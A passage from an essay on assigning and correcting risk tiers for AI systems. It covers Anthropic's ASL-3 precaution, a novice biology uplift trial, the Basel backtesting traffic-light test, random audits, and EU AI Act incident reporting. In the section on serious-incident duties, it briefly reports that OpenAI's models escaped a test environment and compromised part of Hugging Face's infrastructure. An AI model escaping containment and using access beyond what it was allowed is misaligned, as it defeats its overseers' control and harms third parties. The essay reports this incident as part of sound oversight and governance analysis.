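Anthropic allowed for unseen harm in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before determining whether the model needed them. The protections were meant to make it harder to steal the model or use it to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a danger threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 had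 not crossed the threshold.

Nine months later, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published a trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models, including Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. This result could be taken as evidence that the precaution was unnecessary.

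The trial does not show that Anthropic made the wrong decision in May 2025. The company could not have known the result then, and it had to judge whether it could rule out a serious danger, which the trial did not do either. So few people finished that the trial would have missed a true doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Classifying by the upper bound would mean planning for more than double the success rate, rather than the modest help that the best estimate suggests.

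Participants with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since models and people's skill in using them are both improving. The effect was much larger on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

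The trial is still evidence for a lower tier. It suggests that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into capable virologists within two months, an outcome some people had feared. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A larger trial with a similar result and a narrower range would have been a good reason to relax the protections for that model, at least if novices were the main concern.

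A provisional tier also has drawbacks if the danger never materializes. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters would sometimes block legitimate questions and could slow honest researchers. It reduced this problem by aiming the filters at a narrow class of weapons information, and it limited delays by preparing the protections in advance. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began this work even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections. An organization that starts building safeguards only after it assigns the higher tier would have to wait much longer.

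The objection about attention applies again if an organization can never rule out the higher tier. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that a different threshold, for AI that could automate AI research, was "increasingly difficult" to rule out, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. If every new model goes into the higher tier because nobody can show that it belongs in the lower one, the tier no longer separates dangerous models from the rest.

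Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the original version tied each level of capability to a set of required protections. The new version also has the company publish regular reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. A version that took effect on 26 May 2026 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A detailed risk report can distinguish between models in the same tier. A developer with a handful of leading models can write such a report, but a bank with 500 models would still need a quick way to decide which to examine first.

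## How can a tier be corrected once a system is in use?

Some of an organization's first tiers will be wrong, however carefully it chooses them, and it needs a way to find them. Bank regulators have handled a similar problem since the 1990s by routinely comparing a bank's predicted losses with the losses that follow.

### The traffic-light test for banks

Large banks use models to estimate the daily trading loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days, a measure called 99% *value at risk*. When a bank's estimates are higher, regulators require it to hold more capital to absorb losses, so a model that estimates too low saves the bank money.

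The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from major economies, designed a check on these models in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). A supervisor looks at the last 250 trading days, or about a year, and counts the *exceptions*, the days on which the loss exceeded the estimate. A sound model should have 2.5 on average. As exceptions mount, the supervisor raises the multiplier that sets the bank's capital:

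| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the current multipliers, which apply to a different measure of risk. The percentage increases are almost the same, at 13% for five exceptions and 33% for ten or more.

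A sound model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions in a year, according to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. A model whose estimates cover only 98% of days has a 43.9% chance of having fewer than five and so staying in the green zone, and one that covers 97% has a 12.8% chance. Starting the penalties at seven exceptions would reduce the false alarms to 1.4%, but the 97% model would then avoid penalties 37.5% of the time. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, so the Committee added a middle zone for results that could come from either a sound or a flawed model.

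In that zone, the 1996 framework requires the bank to show that its model is sound if it wants to avoid the increase. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic. The Committee allowed for one rare case, in which a sudden market change produces many exceptions with the same cause.

### A version for AI

An organization could test a risk tier in the same way if it recorded the error rate the tier is based on. The lender in the earlier example estimated that its AI tool would wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant per 1,000 decisions. If staff recheck 2,500 random decisions every quarter, they should find 2.5 wrongful refusals on average, so the bank zones can be used almost unchanged. If they find four or fewer, the tier stays the same. If they find five to nine, the team that runs the tool has to explain each error and justify keeping the tier. If they find ten or more, the tool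 moves to a higher tier.

If the true rate were 4.7 per 1,000, the upper bound from the lender's tests, the tool would land in the red zone about three times in four and in the green zone less than 1% of the time. At 15 minutes per decision, the check would take 625 hours a quarter, which is more than one full-time job.

The comparison with banks does not hold for severe failures, because a bank gets a result every trading day, while severe AI failures may be years apart. If an organization rates a system on the assumption that it will fail severely once a century on average, and the true rate is once a decade, there is still a 61% chance that nothing severe happens in the first five years.

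The bank test also counts exceptions without considering their size. A daily loss of 100 times the bank's estimate counts the same as one slightly above it. The Basel Committee told supervisors to worry more about large exceptions, but the multipliers in the table don't depend on size. If losses are heavy-tailed, the size of the worst loss may matter more than the number of exceptions.

An organization would therefore have to use near misses and smaller errors as signals. It should decide beforehand which events count, because people tend to find a harmless near miss reassuring. These signals are most useful when small and severe failures have the same cause. At Wells Fargo, one wrong fee in one borrower's file was evidence about thousands of other files. A count of Cruise's minor collisions would have been much weaker evidence about whether a car might drag someone. Nobody knows how many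 near misses to expect for each severe AI failure, so a rising count can show that a system is getting worse but not how bad its worst failure would be.

AI systems also change, so old results are a poor guide to the current version. Banks have a related problem because they buy and sell all day. They now have to compare their estimates with both the actual result and the result they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions. An organization could likewise run last quarter's cases through a new version of its AI and count the errors, but this would not show how people behave differently with the new version.

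### Random audits of the lower tier

Few organizations would pay for quarterly checks on every system they consider harmless. A cheaper way to find mistakes is to pick some lower-tier systems at random and examine them as thoroughly as higher-tier ones.

In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, the lower tier held 830, of which 20 could do severe harm. An audit of 200 would include about five of those 20. If an organization audits 200 of its own 830 lower-tier systems and finds no severe ones, then by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the tier, or about 12 systems, could still be severe. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 10, because the auditors have already checked almost a quarter of the tier. If they recognize only half of the severe systems they examine, the limit roughly doubles.

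Even if each audit took 8.5 working days, like the shorter of the two reviews considered earlier, 200 audits would take 1,700 days, half of what the reviewers in that example had for a year. The organization could spread the audits over several years, or pick systems with many users more often. The second approach still gives a valid estimate for the whole tier as long as the organization knows each system's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

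Audits that start only after a complaint can't give such an estimate. Suppose complaints lead to 30 audits and six of those systems turn out to be severe. That 20% rate may not hold for the whole tier, because people complain about systems that cause trouble. There may also be more than six severe systems, because nobody has examined the other 800. Faults that customers can't see, such as the one in Wells Fargo's mortgage tool, wouldn't appear in the complaints.

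Following up complaints is still an efficient way to find some bad systems. In this example, one in five audits prompted by complaints finds a severe system, compared with about one in 40 random audits if 20 of the 830 systems are severe. An organization that can do only a few audits may reasonably use most of them to follow up complaints, but it shouldn't use the results to claim that the rest of the tier is safe.

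### When to reconsider a tier

An organization can also decide in advance which changes will reopen a classification. Growth is the easiest change to measure. If the lender starts with 500 applications a day and monthly audits, the upper bound on harm is about $280,000, or level 3 on the severity scale. By the harm formula, that bound would reach $1 million, the top of level 3, at about 1,770 applications a day. The lender could write that number into the original approval, so that nobody has to remember to review the classification later.

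Detection time works the same way. At 500 applications a day, the upper bound reaches $1 million if a fault runs for 106 days. If staff find a fault that has run for longer than that, the rating was based on a false assumption about detection time, even if the fault did little damage.

A new purpose is harder to notice because it can develop in small steps. A bank's chatbot may start by only answering questions, then gain access to account records, and later the power to issue refunds. Requiring a review of the rating whenever a system gains a new power would catch these steps, and might have led Boeing to reexamine MCAS after expanding it.

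After a serious incident, the organization should review the system that failed and any others that share its model, data or vendor. An incident at another company can also justify a review. Anthropic found its own security incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search.

The AI Act includes some of these ideas. Its current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate risks using data they gather after release. The systems must also keep logs that help identify new risks and substantial modifications. Neither requirement applies to a system wrongly placed outside the high-risk tier.

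### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists as one aim an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. According to the guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most widespread or severe cases. They can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

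The duty formally began on 2 August 2026. But under the amended Article 113, the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so the duty probably has little practical effect on those systems yet.

When it does, two gaps will limit what regulators can learn. An incident is serious only if it leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), so most near misses would seem not to count. Article 73 also covers only high-risk systems, so it will produce no reports about systems in the lower tiers, where under-classification would show up. Regulators may still hear about some failures in those systems through other laws or the press.

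Companies may also disagree about which incidents are serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the question of how to apply the threshold for seriousness uniformly, since it determines whether anyone has to report an incident.

Under a separate duty, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act considers to pose systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty has already led to a disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI disclosed this to European regulators as well as to the public. They argue that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

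Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which several nonprofits objected that the Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

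### How regulators change a tier

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law, but only if the use falls within one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, as long as this doesn't reduce overall protection. An airline's refund chatbot would probably fit none of the eight areas, so the Commission could not add such chatbots under this power, however much harm they did.

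The European Commission must consider every year whether the list in Annex III needs changing. For its first review, reported in *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it consulted member states and the public and analyzed AI incident databases. Many member states saw no need to amend the list yet, largely because the high-risk rules had not started to apply. Their caution is understandable, but experience with the listed uses won't reveal much about the uses that legislators left out.

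Legislators have already both tightened and loosened the tiers. The Digital Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. For systems not intended to create such material, the ban applies only if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The same law narrowed the definition of a "safety component", the term that had made many systems hard to classify. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

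Medical devices offer an older example. In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, and for years kept such products in the middle risk class. After thousands of reports of complications, it moved them to the highest class in 2016, which required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness. In 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling them because their evidence was not good enough. The correction worked, but it came 14 years after the first clearance, and many of the women whose injuries prompted it could not have the mesh fully removed.

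### Companies that avoid finding faults

Correcting tiers on the basis of companies' own reports can reward the companies that monitor their AI least. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious faults a year. One monitors its AI closely and reports 16, while the other barely monitors and reports four. A regulator who judged them by their reports would move the first company's systems up a tier and leave the second company's where they were.

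The Basel standard partly addresses this by counting a day as an exception if a bank can't produce its loss or its estimate for that day. An organization could similarly count a skipped audit or a missing log as an error, so that a team gains nothing by failing to look. This works only for scheduled checks, so it can't penalize a company for missing a fault that nobody had told it to look for.

Reporting an incident also has to leave the reporter better off than staying silent. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure lawyers, but a report can still lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity. The penalty waiver for US pilots who report their own violations goes further, although without a comparison group it is hard to know how many accidents it has prevented.

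The remedy with the best evidence is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. False reports fell sharply when the Gujarat pollution experiment did this, but the experiment also changed how auditors were paid and checked, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. No published study appears to have tried these changes on AI systems, or to have tested random audits of low-tier AI.

### Overreaction and tiers that only move up

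One vivid failure can push a whole group of systems into a higher tier. If one of 400 similar chatbots causes serious harm in a year, the true yearly rate could plausibly be from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 85, which is too wide a range to determine which tier the other 399 belong in. A sensible but untested approach is for the organization to raise the failed chatbot's tier at once and take 90 days to check whether the others share the fault. The higher tier would then lapse unless the organization had found a reason to keep it.

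If systems can never move to a lower tier, a scheme gradually loses its ability to distinguish between them. If 5% of the lower tier moved up every year and none moved back, 40% of the original lower tier would be in the higher one after ten years. In the bank test, exceptions expire because the supervisor counts only the last 12 months. The Food and Drug Administration also moves devices to lower classes. In 2020 it moved some software that points out suspicious areas in medical images from the highest class to the middle one.

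A tier for rare failures shouldn't expire as easily as a bank's exceptions, because a year without a severe failure proves little. By the rule of three, ruling out a severe failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checked uses with no severe failure. A system with few users may never reach that number. Its owner would have a better case for a lower tier after limiting what the system can do or showing that staff catch its errors within days.
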